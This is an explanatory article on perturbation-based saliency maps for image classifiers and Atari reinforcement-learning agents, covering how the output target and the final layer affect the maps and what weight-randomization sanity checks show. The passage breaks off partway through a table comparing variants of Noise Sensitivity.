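# How perturbation-based saliency maps depend on a network's final layer and on the output being explained

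## What is a perturbation-based saliency map?

A saliency map gives each part of a neural network's input, usually each pixel of an image, a score meant to show how much that part mattered to the network's output. People usually view the map as a heat map laid over the image. To make a perturbation-based saliency map, one alters part of the image, for instance by covering it with a gray square, runs the network again, and scores that part by how much the output changes. If covering a dog's face makes a classifier much less confident that the picture shows a dog, the face gets a high score.

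Researchers first made such maps for image classifiers and later for deep reinforcement learning agents, networks that learn by trial and error to choose actions, often in Atari video games. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) lists 32 works that use saliency maps to explain an agent's actions, ten of them perturbation-based. These networks have several outputs, so anyone measuring how far the output has moved must choose which of them to measure.

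### The final layer and its outputs

The networks in this literature mostly share one overall shape. A stack of layers turns the pixels into a list of numbers, the features, written h. A final layer of weights, written W, then turns the features into the outputs:

z = Wh + b

Here b is a list of constants. Each row of W holds the weights for one output, so each output is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. All the outputs share everything before the final layer, so they differ only in their weights on the features and in their constants.

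A network's outputs mean different things depending on how it was trained. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) describes a deep Q-network that takes the last four frames of a game, in gray and at 84 by 84 pixels, and computes 256 features from them. Its final layer has between 4 and 18 outputs, one for each action the game allows. Each output is a Q-value, the agent's estimate of the future reward from taking that action now and following its policy (its rule for choosing actions) afterwards. A trained agent normally takes the action with the highest Q-value. The design is old but still the standard introduction to deep reinforcement learning, and Bista (2026) gives it a chapter in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

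An actor-critic agent has an actor, which chooses the action, and a critic, which estimates how good the current state is. In A3C, the version introduced in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Badia et al., 2016), the two typically share every layer except the output layer. In that layer, the actor outputs one raw number per action, and the critic outputs a single number for the whole state.

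An image classifier is simpler, with one raw number per class. The raw numbers of a classifier or an actor go by the name of logits, and a function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

p(a) = exp(z(a)) / Σ exp(z(b)), with the sum running over all outputs b

The results are all positive and add up to one. Their entropy, H = −Σ p(a) ln p(a), measures how evenly the probability is spread over the outputs. It is zero when a single output has all the probability and highest when all outputs are equally likely.

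Two more quantities matter for agents. The state value is the future reward to expect from a state, and the advantage of an action is how much better it is than the average action in that state. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Schaul and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the difference with the driving game Enduro, where steering left or right matters only when a collision is near. On an empty road, the state value may be high even though no action has much advantage over the others.

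The advantage is A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where V(s) is the average of the Q-values weighted by how often the policy takes each action. An ordinary deep Q-network has no separate output for V, so researchers usually estimate it with the unweighted mean of the Q-values over all actions. Wang and colleagues build this mean subtraction into their network, and note that it shifts the value and the advantages by a constant but does not change the ranking of the actions.

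To see how these quantities relate, suppose an agent has three actions, with Q-values of 10 for left, 11 for stay and 12 for right.

- The agent goes right, since 12 is the largest.
- The mean is 11, so the advantages are −1, 0 and +1.
- Softmax over the three numbers gives about 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67.
- The entropy of those probabilities is about 0.83, against a maximum of 1.10 for three equal ones.

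A deep Q-network does not need softmax to choose an action; the probabilities here only illustrate the formula. Adding 100 to all three Q-values changes only the estimate of how good the state is. The agent still goes right, and the advantages, probabilities and entropy stay the same.

### Altering the input and comparing outputs

*Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2022) divides saliency methods into three main families. Gradient methods compute how fast an output would change under a tiny change to each pixel. Modified-propagation methods start from the output and use special rules to pass relevance back through the layers to the pixels. Perturbation methods alter whole areas of the input and measure the change in output.

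The perturbation recipe has five steps:

1. Run the network on the original input I and keep its outputs.
2. Alter one region of the input, which gives an altered input I′.
3. Run the network on I′.
4. Compare a chosen quantity before and after, and take the difference as the region's score.
5. Repeat for the other regions, then draw all the scores as a map.

The method doesn't require access to the inside of the network, so it works on any model that one can run. It can be slow, because every altered input needs its own run. When Huber and colleagues timed it on Atari frames, one map took around 11 seconds with a covering patch of a single pixel and around 22 seconds with a blur of one-pixel radius. Larger patches cut the time sharply. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the need for many runs as one of its reasons for using a modified-propagation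 method instead.

Step 2 of the recipe doesn't specify how to alter the region, and step 4 doesn't specify the output target, which is the quantity whose change the map measures. These two choices are separate, though a method's name can seem to settle both. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) sorted 26 explanation methods by how each one removes information, which behavior of the model it explains, and how it condenses the results of many removals into scores. They found that any option on one of these dimensions can be combined with any option on the others, and they built more than 60 new methods this way.

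Zeiler and Fergus (2013) started this line of work with *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. They slid a gray square over photographs and, at each position, recorded the activity of one strong feature inside the network and the probability of the correct class. In a picture of a car, the feature responded most to lettering on the car, while the class probability depended most on the wheel. Both maps used the same photograph and gray square, so the difference between them came from the output being measured.

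For example, suppose that covering a region lowers the three-action agent's Q-values from 10, 11 and 12 to 8, 9 and 10. The region scores 2 if the target is the Q-value of going right, but 0 if the target is the advantage of going right, because that action's Q-value is still one point above the mean. Both scores are correct, since they measure changes in different quantities. Published methods for agents also differ in their targets. Saulières finds some that compare the policy and the state value, others that compare Q-values, and one that compares advantages.

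It is difficult to choose an alteration that removes information without adding new information. A gray square adds a color and four sharp edges, which the network may react to. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, give the example of a gray square that increases a classifier's confidence that an image contains an elephant.

### Occlusion Sensitivity, RISE and LIME

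**Occlusion Sensitivity**, Zeiler and Fergus's method, is the most direct use of the recipe. As *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes it, one covers a square patch of the image with a single color, runs the network, then moves the patch by a fixed step and repeats, going from left to right and top to bottom. A later variant fills the patch with random pixel values instead. In the original experiments, covering a Pomeranian's face made the probability of "pomeranian" drop steeply. When the square covered the face but left a ball visible, the top label became "tennis ball".

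The original paper gives no formula. Huber and colleagues took theirs from a widely available software implementation. Writing q(I) for the one output to explain, such as the Q-value of the chosen action, every pixel λ in the patch gets the score

S(λ) = 1 − q(I′)

The 1 in the formula makes sense for a probability but looks odd for a Q-value. In the example above, where q falls from 12 to 10, the formula gives −9, while the plain drop q(I) − q(I′) gives 2. The two scores differ by the same constant at every position in the image (11 in this case), so rescaling them to a fixed range produces identical maps. Patches rank higher the more their removal lowers the chosen output, so those whose removal raises it rank at the bottom.

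**RISE**, short for Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation, covers many places at once. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, multiply the image by random masks that keep some areas and darken others, and record the chosen output for each masked image. A pixel's score is the average output over the masks that kept it. With N masks, and p for the probability that a mask keeps a given spot, the estimate is

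S(λ) = (1 / (p·N)) · Σ q(I ⊙ Mᵢ) · Mᵢ(λ)

where ⊙ stands for multiplication pixel by pixel and Mᵢ(λ) is the value of mask i at pixel λ. If the output tends to be high whenever a pixel stays visible, that pixel ends up with a high score.

The masks start as small grids of zeros and ones. The method enlarges each grid smoothly to slightly more than the size of the image, then crops it at a random offset. It uses these smooth, blotchy masks instead of switching each pixel on or off independently because independent switching would allow an enormous number of possible masks, and scattered changes to single pixels can greatly change a network's output for no meaningful reason.

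A RISE map also depends on which class is chosen as the target. For a photograph of several sheep, a standard classifier gave "cow" as well as "sheep" as a label. The map for "cow" highlighted the black sheep, while the map for "sheep" highlighted the white ones. Each masked run yields the scores of all classes, so the second map can be computed by changing q in the sum, without running the network again.

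**LIME**, for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, fits a simple model to the complicated one. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, first divide the image into superpixels, patches of neighboring pixels that look alike. They then create many versions of the image in which a random selection of superpixels is gray, and run the network on each. Finally they fit a linear model that predicts the network's output from a list z′ of ones and zeros, one entry per superpixel, with 1 for visible and 0 for gray. The fit looks for the weights w that minimize

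Σ k(z) · (q(z) − w·z′)²

over the altered images z. The factor k(z) is larger the closer an altered image is to the original, so that the linear model is most accurate near the input in question. In practice the method also limits how many superpixels may have a weight at all; for one classifier example the limit was ten.

A superpixel's weight is its score, and all its pixels share that score, so LIME maps look like mosaics with hard borders. For a classifier with many classes, Ribeiro and colleagues fit a separate linear model for each class they want to explain, so each LIME explanation also targets one output. On the hardware of the time, the fitting took about ten minutes for one prediction of a large image network.

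Covert and colleagues classify these three methods as closely related because all of them replace pixels with a fixed value and measure the effect on a single prediction. They differ mainly in how they calculate importance. One removes a single patch at a time, another averages over random masks, and the third fits a linear model.

### Noise Sensitivity

The method that Greydanus and colleagues designed for Atari agents departs from the other three in both the alteration and the output target. Its alteration is a blur. Let A be a blurred copy of the whole frame, and let M be a mask that is close to 1 at a chosen pixel (i, j) and fades smoothly to 0 around it, in the shape of a Gaussian bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 pixels. The altered frame is

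I′ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M

Near (i, j) the frame is almost entirely the blurred copy, which blends smoothly into the untouched original farther away. Greydanus and colleagues think of this as adding spatial uncertainty. If the ball in Pong is at (i, j), the blur smears its pixels, and the frame no longer shows exactly where the ball is. They alter only the newest frame, so their agents' memory still carries over information from the unaltered earlier frames.

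The score is half the squared distance between the actor's outputs before and after:

S = ½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

In this formula, π(I) is the list of logits for all actions. The score is half the sum of the squared changes in these logits over every action a, ½ Σ (π(I, a) − π(I′, a))². It is never negative, and a rise in a logit counts as much as a fall of the same size. To save time, the method scores only every fifth pixel in each direction, which requires 256 blurred copies for these agents' 80 by 80 frames. It then enlarges the coarse map to the size of the game screen.

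The critic gets a map of its own, from the same blurred frames and with the state value V as the output target:

S = ½ (V(I) − V(I′))²

Greydanus and colleagues draw the actor's map in blue and the critic's in red over the same frame, and the two often mark quite different regions.

In a footnote, they report that logits gave sharper maps than softmax probabilities did, but they offer no reason. One likely reason is that softmax shrinks changes in the logits when one action is already almost certain. For example, if three actions have logits 0, 0 and 10, the third has a probability of about 0.9999. A blur that lowers its logit to 7 only reduces that probability to about 0.998, so the blurred spot would show up strongly on a map of logits but be almost blank on a map of probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged but still raises the score S.

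The name is misleading. It is Huber and colleagues who call the method Noise Sensitivity in their comparison, and who describe its alteration as adding noise. But the operation they then specify is a Gaussian blur, and a blur contains nothing random: the same frame and the same location always give the same altered frame. Their version differs from the original in small ways. It blurs a circle of adjustable radius r and moves on by r pixels each time. (The same comparison includes a fifth method, SARFA, whose score rewards changes confined to the chosen action.)

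Their agents are also deep Q-networks rather than actor-critic agents, which changes what the formula measures. Deep Q-networks have no actor logits, so Huber and colleagues use the list of all Q-values as π(I). For the three-action agent, a region whose blurring lowers the Q-values from 10, 11 and 12 to 8, 9 and 10 then scores ½ (4 + 4 + 4) = 6. A region whose blurring lowers only the Q-value of going right, from 12 to 10, scores ½ · 4 = 2, even though the agent's preferred action then falls below "stay". Occlusion Sensitivity, which uses the drop in the chosen action's Q-value, would give both regions the same score.

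## How can one test whether a map depends on the network's weights?

Replacing a network's weights with random numbers erases everything it has learned, so a map that explains how the network reached its output should change too. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) bases its parameter randomization test on this reasoning. The test uses the same method to make two maps of the same input, one with the trained network and one after some or all of its weights have been replaced with random ones. If the maps are nearly identical, the first cannot have depended much on the weights that were replaced.

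Such a check is useful because a convincing appearance is weak evidence that a map depends on the network's weights. An edge detector, a classical filter that marks sharp changes in brightness, involves no network, yet its output can look very similar to a saliency map. The outline of a bird in the map for "bird" readily persuades viewers that the network used the bird, even though an edge detector draws the same outline.

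### Randomizing the network

The test comes in two forms. Cascading randomization starts at the final layer and works down toward the input, keeping the earlier replacements, until the whole network is random. Independent randomization replaces one layer at a time and leaves all the others as trained. In a network of four layers, numbered from the input, the random layers at each step are:

| Step | Cascading | Independent |
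|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 and 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 4, 3 and 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4, 3, 2 and 1 | 1 |

Only the first step of a cascade isolates the final layer. At that step, the features h are those of the trained network, and only W and b in z = Wh + b are randomized. From the second step on, h changes too. A map that does not depend on the final layer would stay the same at step 1 but could still change a lot by step 4. Testing for dependence on the final layer therefore requires looking at the first step separately, rather than at an average over the whole cascade.

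A companion test trains a new network on the same images with their labels shuffled, so that a picture of a 3 may carry the label 7, and compares its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. Since the shuffled labels are unrelated to the images, the new network can only memorize them. Adebayo and colleagues trained it until its accuracy on the shuffled training set was above 95 percent; its accuracy on new images stayed at chance. Similar maps from the two networks would suggest that the method does not reflect the relationship between images and labels.

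That inference is weaker than the one from random weights. One reviewer of *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) pointed out, in a review published by NIPS, that the features that help a network memorize an image might be the same ones that help classify it. Two networks could then respond to the same pixels for different reasons, and a good method would give both the same map.

### Measuring how alike two maps are

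Adebayo and colleagues used four measures of similarity, and each of them can miss something.

Two of them are versions of Spearman's rank correlation. To compute it, one ranks the pixels by score in each map and compares the ranks. With n pixels, no ties, and d for the difference between a pixel's two ranks, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

The result is 1 if both maps rank the pixels in the same order, around 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. One of the two versions first takes the absolute value of every score, which removes the distinction between pixels that raise the output and pixels that lower it.

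For example, suppose four pixels have the scores 4, 3, −2 and −1 with the trained network, and −4, −3, 2 and 1 after randomization. Every pixel that counted in favor of the output now counts against it, and vice versa. The signed rank correlation is −1, but the correlation without signs is 1 because the absolute scores are 4, 3, 2 and 1 in both maps. The signed correlation can mislead in the other direction, because it falls to around zero if the signs flip at random, even when the large scores stay on the same pixels.

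Neither version uses the positions of the pixels, so shifting a finely detailed map sideways by one pixel can lower the rank correlation a lot, even though a viewer would hardly notice.

The structural similarity index, or SSIM, is closer to what a viewer sees. It compares two maps A and B in small windows, 5 pixels wide in these experiments, and averages the results. For each window, the formula that Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) give in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* is

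SSIM = (2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) · (2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

Here μ is the mean score in the window, σ² is the variance, σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants. The covariance is high when the two maps' scores rise and fall together, and zero on average when one map is pure noise. This gives noisy methods an advantage, because their maps score as very different after randomization simply because noisy maps don't resemble each other.

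SSIM also has no obvious threshold below which two maps stop being similar. *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods* (2023) sets it at 0.99, based on research into how people perceive similar images, and calls a method sensitive for a given image only if the map changes whichever layer is randomized. Requiring a change for every layer is strict, but the threshold is lenient, since a map with an SSIM of 0.95 already counts as changed.

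The last measure is the correlation between the two maps' histograms of gradients. One divides each map into cells, here 16 by 16 pixels, and measures how strongly brightness changes in each direction within each cell. The Pearson correlation between the two resulting lists of numbers shows whether the maps contain similar outlines, but not exactly where in a cell an outline lies. In its common form, the measure also ignores whether brightness rises or falls across an edge, so a map and its photographic negative have the same histograms.

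To check that high similarity values are meaningful, Adebayo and colleagues compared maps of 50 photographs with random noise, and random noise with more random noise. The average values were all close to zero, the largest being 0.078. But zero is not always the right baseline, because two maps of the same photograph can share the photograph's structure even if the networks that produced them have nothing in common. One of the methods they tested multiplies its maps by the photograph itself.

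### Which maps changed

For photographs, Adebayo and colleagues used Inception v3, an image classifier trained on the labeled collection ImageNet. They randomized it in 17 steps, starting with the final layer and then one block of layers at a time. They also trained two smaller networks, one convolutional and one fully connected, on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing). On MNIST, the convolutional network classified 99.2 percent of the test images correctly, and the fully connected network 98.7 percent. They drew the new weights from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.01, cut off at the extremes. Weights from a uniform distribution led to the same results. They used SSIM and histograms of gradients only for ImageNet, because both measures suit natural photographs.

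Nearly all the methods they tested use gradients, though the appendix includes one perturbation method, which searches for a mask. Four of the gradient-based methods matter most here:

- The plain gradient map shows how fast the logit of the chosen class changes with each pixel.
- GradCAM works on the last convolutional layer, whose output is a stack of coarse images called channels. It adds up the channels, weighting each by the average gradient of the class score with respect to it, and keeps only the positive part of the sum.
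- Guided Backpropagation computes a gradient but alters it on the way back. As Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, it sets negative values to zero whenever it passes a ReLU, a unit that lets positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero.
- Integrated Gradients starts from a baseline image, usually black. It averages the gradient along a straight path from the baseline to the actual image, then multiplies each pixel's average by the difference between the two images at that pixel.

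Gradient and GradCAM maps changed sharply as soon as the final layer was randomized, and they stayed different through the rest of the cascade. Inception v3 averages each channel over the image and feeds the averages to the final layer, so the weight GradCAM gives to a channel is the final layer's weight for the chosen class, divided by a constant. Randomizing the final layer therefore changes how GradCAM combines the channels.

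Guided Backpropagation maps hardly changed. The first version of the paper wrongly reported that they were completely invariant. In an erratum on their code page, Adebayo and colleagues explain that randomizing the lower layers does distort the map, although it still looks a lot like the input image. The finding for the higher layers, including the final layer, stands.

Integrated Gradients maps, taken in absolute value, looked much the same after randomization, with the outline of the object still visible. But with signs kept, their rank correlation with the original maps fell to about zero once the top layers were random. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, saw the same drop on an Inception model. The rank correlation was close to zero after they randomized only the last layer, and stayed there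 as they randomized the rest of the network.

### The effect of dropping the signs

The disagreement over Integrated Gradients began with an earlier workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, in which Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reported that random and trained networks produce similar maps, both by eye and by rank correlation. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients, replied in a note. They tested only their own method, and only on MNIST, and traced the high correlations to two choices in the analysis.

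Rank correlation can overstate how similar two maps are if it includes pixels whose score is zero for any network. A black pixel has the same value in the image and in a black baseline, so the difference is zero, which makes its score zero whatever the weights. Nearly 80 percent of a typical MNIST image is black. When pixels are ranked by the absolute value of their scores, all these black pixels tie for last in both maps, and this alone produces a high correlation. Sundararajan and Taly generated pairs of lists of random positive numbers, with zeros in the same half of the positions, and found a rank correlation above 0.8.

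They then left out the black pixels but still used absolute values. The correlation dropped sharply when the output layer was random, and leveled off at around 0.4. The remaining correlation comes from multiplying by the image, since a bright pixel tends to get a larger score than a dim one even if the gradients are random. Multiplying two random lists by the same image gave an average correlation of 0.424, so 0.4 is about the lowest correlation this comparison can give.

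The other choice was to drop the signs. When Sundararajan and Taly kept them, the correlation fell to 0.0, even with the black pixels included. With signs, the black pixels rank in the middle, and the others rank above or below them more or less at random. In maps that show positive and negative scores separately, parts of a handwritten 8 changed sign as the network became random.

The signed maps therefore pass the test. The later paper, which replaced the workshop version, reports the rank correlation with and without signs, and the two sets of numbers do not really conflict. However, people often look at maps without signs, and these keep much of their appearance when the weights are randomized. Sundararajan and Taly accept that visualization needs more work and say they have not shown the maps to be trustworthy.

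Kokhlikyan and colleagues tested the effect of the multiplication by computing maps without it. On photographs, this cut the SSIM between original and randomized maps by about half. On MNIST networks trained with shuffled labels, the ordinary maps still showed the structure of the digit, while the maps without the multiplication looked random. The multiplication made little difference in a sentiment classifier for text, because each word is represented as a long list of numbers, and summing the signed scores over that list cancels most of the word's own pattern.

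The choice of score determines whether a perturbation-based map keeps the sign of each change. Occlusion Sensitivity keeps it, while Noise Sensitivity loses it by squaring every change.

### What passing and failing establish

A map that hardly changes when a layer's weights are randomized contains little information about what that layer had learned. It is therefore a poor tool for any purpose that depends on that information, such as finding out why the network confuses two classes. This applies only to the layers that were random at the time. A map that hardly changes at the first step of a cascade may still depend heavily on the features computed by the layers not yet randomized, and it may also reflect the network's architecture, which randomization does not change.

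Passing the test establishes less than failing it, because the test measures only whether a map changes, and a method can change its maps for bad reasons. For example, a method that ignored the network and drew new random noise every time would get a perfect result, with a similarity of around zero at every step, but its maps would explain nothing. A NIPS reviewer made the general point that the test can identify bad explanations but not really good ones. Passing is at best a necessary condition for a good method, and later critics doubt even that. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), for example, argue that some failures come from the tasks used in the experiments, not from the methods.

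The test also doesn't show why a map fails it. In the workshop paper, Adebayo and colleagues guessed that the maps mostly capture low-level features such as edges, which a convolutional network picks up even with random weights. A more exact explanation now exists for one family of methods.

### Why many modified-propagation maps ignore later layers

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, tested eight modified-propagation methods. Only one, DeepLIFT, produced maps that depended on the weights of the later layers. For several of the others, the maps did not depend on those weights because of a property of matrix multiplication.

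Take the z⁺ rule, which Layer-wise Relevance Propagation uses in one of its versions. Each unit in a layer has some relevance r, and divides it among the units below in proportion to their positive contributions:

r(i) = Σ_j [ z⁺(i, j) / Σ_k z⁺(k, j) ] · r(j)

Here z(i, j) is the activation of lower unit i times its weight to upper unit j, and z⁺ is the same number with negative values set to zero. One step down is thus a multiplication by a matrix M whose entries are never negative. The whole map is a long product of such matrices, applied to the list of relevances at the top:

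map = M₁ M₂ … M_L · r_top

As the number of non-negative matrices grows, their product approaches a rank-one matrix, whose columns are all multiples of a single column u. Multiplying a rank-one matrix by any list gives u times some number. The list at the top can then affect only that number, and rescaling the map for display removes that number's effect.

A small example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose every layer has two units, and every step down uses the same matrix, with rows (0.7, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.6). Start once with all the relevance on the first unit and once with all of it on the second:

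| Steps down | Start: (1, 0) | Start: (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.70, 0.30) | (0.40, 0.60) |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) |
| 3 | (0.58, 0.42) | (0.56, 0.44) |
| 4 | (0.57, 0.43) | (0.57, 0.43) |

After four steps, the results from the two opposite starting points agree to two decimals. In a real network the matrices differ from layer to layer, but the effect is similar. Randomizing the final layer, or choosing another class to explain, changes the list at the top of the chain, but the many layers below erase the difference. If the list at the top contains negative entries, the number in front of u can be negative, which reverses the map's signs. Sixt and colleagues allowed for such flips when they computed SSIM.

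Guided Backpropagation does not fit this account, because the weights it multiplies by can be negative. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) identifies a separate cause. It proves that in a three-layer convolutional network with random weights and enough filters, Guided Backpropagation approximately reproduces the input image, regardless of the class being explained. In a trained network, its map of a cat photograph also stayed nearly the same when the top class was replaced with randomly chosen classes, while the plain gradient map changed greatly.

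In *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) explain both kinds of method with one theory. They argue that these rules discard negative terms at each layer, which pulls the result toward the input image, and that random weights do not disturb this process. They also set most of the weights in a layer to zero, which damaged the maps far more than random weights did. So although the maps survive the replacement of learned weights with random ones, it would be too strong to say that they are independent of the later layers in every respect.

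Both accounts concern rules for passing relevance backward, which Occlusion Sensitivity, RISE, LIME and Noise Sensitivity don't have. These methods only run the network forward, using all the weights of every layer, including the negative ones. They have no chain of non-negative matrices that could converge to rank one, and they don't filter a backward signal. When one of their maps hardly changes after the final layer is randomized, as happened with Noise Sensitivity on Atari agents, there must be a different cause.

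## What did the test show for maps of Atari agents?

Huber and colleagues ran the parameter randomization test on five perturbation-based methods and found that randomizing the output layer's weights had little effect on Noise Sensitivity maps. When they changed the method to score only the chosen action, its maps depended far more on the learned weights. As far as they knew, nobody had previously run the test on different types of perturbation-based map for any kind of model.

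### The agents and the five methods

They trained four deep Q-networks, one for each of four Atari games. In Ms. Pac-Man, the player eats pellets in a maze and avoids ghosts. In Space Invaders, the player shoots at rows of descending aliens. In Frostbite, the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo, and in Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Deep Q-networks play Breakout and Space Invaders very well but are bad at Frostbite and Ms. Pac-Man. Huber (2024) explains in *Towards a Combined Local and Global Explanation Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that this choice covers both agents that play optimally and agents that are prone to errors. People often want a map because an agent has made a mistake, so testing maps of bad players is useful too.

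Each network has five layers of weights: three convolutional layers, one fully connected layer, and the output layer.

The maps depend on settings such as the size of the patch. Huber and colleagues tried 4,918 combinations and kept, for each method, the best one that needed at most three seconds per map. They judged the combinations by an insertion metric on ten Pac-Man states, and did not tune anything for the randomization test. In their view, that test identifies methods that don't work at all but does not measure how well the others work. The parameter tables in *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* lead to these settings:

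| Method | Alteration | Outputs that count toward the score |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion Sensitivity | Black square, 2 by 2 pixels | The chosen action |
| Noise Sensitivity | Blurred circle, radius 3 pixels | All actions together |
| SARFA | Black circle, radius 2 pixels | Mainly the chosen action |
| RISE | 1,000 random masks, enlarged from 8 by 8 grids | The chosen action |
| LIME | Random sets of superpixels turned black | The chosen action |

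SARFA starts from the drop in the chosen action's softmax probability and reduces the score if the alteration also changes how the other actions compare with each other. The test includes three versions of LIME, each using a different algorithm to divide the frame into superpixels.

### Randomizing the agents and comparing the maps

Huber and colleagues randomized the network's layers in a five-step cascade, starting with the output layer, then the fully connected layer below it, then the three convolutional layers from top to bottom. With 1,000 states per game, this gave 20,000 comparisons with the trained agents' maps for each method.

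They don't specify whether the map of a randomized agent explains the action the trained agent chose or the one the randomized agent prefers. Either way, the weights for that action are random, so a map that depends on them should change.

They used three measures of similarity: Spearman's rank correlation, SSIM, and the correlation of histograms of gradients. The SSIM windows were 7 pixels wide. The histogram cells were 3 by 3 pixels, whereas Adebayo and colleagues used 16 by 16 cells for photographs.

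Random weights can also reverse the order of a map's scores, so that the region with the largest effect gets the lowest score instead of the highest. Following Sixt and colleagues, Huber and colleagues therefore computed every similarity twice, once with the new map unchanged and once with all its scores multiplied by −1, and kept the larger result. For rank correlation, this is the same as taking the absolute value, so −0.8 counts as 0.8.

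This makes the test stricter for methods that keep the sign of each change, because a complete reversal no longer counts as a difference. But it only helps if the whole map reverses. If only half of the important regions change sign, both versions of the new map can still have a low rank correlation with the original.

To check that high values indicate similar maps, they also measured the similarity of 100 pairs of random maps. For maps with uniformly distributed scores, the averages were 0.0087 for rank correlation, 0.0136 for SSIM and 0.0096 for histograms of gradients. For maps with normally distributed scores, they were 0.0093, 0.0374 and 0.0087.

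The rank correlations are about as low as they could be. Even two unrelated maps of 84 by 84 pixels have an absolute rank correlation of about 0.0095 on average, because chance puts the correlation slightly above or below zero and taking the absolute value makes the negative ones positive.

However, real maps of the same game state have something in common even when they come from different networks. Blurring a uniformly black part of the screen doesn't change the frame, so that part's Noise Sensitivity score is zero for any network, trained or random. A similarity well above 0.01 is therefore not enough to show that a method ignores the weights, and comparing several methods on the same states is more informative.

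### Which maps depended on the weights

Huber and colleagues plot their similarity values instead of listing them in a table, so the direction of each result is clearer than its exact size.

Most of the methods depended on the learned weights, with two exceptions, LIME and Noise Sensitivity. Huber and colleagues judge the dependence of the other methods to be generally comparable to that of the best gradient-based methods tested by Adebayo and colleagues and the best modified-propagation methods tested by Sixt and colleagues. The comparison is loose because the earlier studies used image classifiers instead of agents, and at least Adebayo and colleagues set up their similarity measures differently. An earlier version of *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* advises treating it with caution.

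LIME did well on rank correlation and SSIM, but its histograms of gradients remained very similar after randomization. Huber and colleagues think the superpixels are a more likely reason than a real lack of dependence on the weights. LIME divides the frame into superpixels using only the frame itself, so the hard borders between them are in the same places for the trained and the randomized agent. Histograms of gradients respond to edges, so they can remain similar even when the scores change completely. For example, if two neighboring superpixels score 0.2 and 0.9 with the trained agent, and 0.7 and 0.1 with a randomized one, both maps still have an edge in the same place.

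This explanation is plausible and fits the low values on the other two measures, but Huber and colleagues did not test it. An easy test would be to give every superpixel a random score, without using any network, and measure how similar two such maps are. If the similarity were about as high as LIME's, the superpixels would be enough to explain LIME's result. The random maps in the calibration can't be used for this because they have no superpixels.

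Noise Sensitivity had a more serious problem, because its maps depended little on the weights of the output layer, especially compared with Occlusion Sensitivity's maps. An agent with a random output layer has arbitrary preferences among the actions. If randomizing that layer leaves the map the same, a viewer can learn little from the map about why the trained agent preferred one action to another. Huber and colleagues consider it crucial for a faithful map to depend on the output layer, since that layer has the highest impact on the network's decision.

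### The earlier result for RISE

In the earlier version of the paper, which did not include SARFA, RISE also failed the test. Its maps became more similar to the original as more layers became random, and nearly all the maps after the first step looked the same. Huber and colleagues suspected that these maps reflected the random masks, because they had used the same masks for every map.

The RISE formula shows how this could happen. Suppose that a randomized network is so insensitive to its input that it gives the same output c for every masked frame. The score is then

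S(λ) = c · (1 / (p·N)) · Σ Mᵢ(λ)

The sum only measures how much of pixel λ the masks happened to leave visible. With a limited number of masks, some pixels are visible a little more often than others, and this pattern appears in the map whatever the network has learned. The trained agent's map also contains this pattern, as background noise, which makes it resemble the maps of random networks.

The published version no longer lists RISE as an exception and doesn't discuss the change. Its set-up differs from that of the earlier version, which used 3,000 masks made from 18 by 18 grids and passed the Q-values through a softmax. The softmax may have mattered. If a random network gives all its actions similar values, each action's probability stays close to one divided by the number of actions, whatever the mask hides, which is nearly the constant output in the example. The final RISE settings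 use raw Q-values, which have no such fixed level. Even if the softmax wasn't the cause, whether a perturbation-based method passes the test may depend on its settings.

Noise Sensitivity showed little dependence on the output layer in both versions. The earlier version used a size setting of 4 pixels for both the blurred circles and the black squares, while the published one used blurred circles with a radius of 3 pixels and squares with a width of 2. The problem is therefore not specific to one radius.

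### Changing the alteration or the score

Noise Sensitivity and Occlusion Sensitivity differ mainly in the alteration and in the score. To find out which of these differences matters, Huber and colleagues built two variants of Noise Sensitivity that each change one of them:

| Method | Alteration | Score | Dependence on the output layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise Sensitivity | Blurred circle | ½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖², all actions | Low |
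| Noise Sensitivity Black | Black circle | ½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖², all actions | Low |
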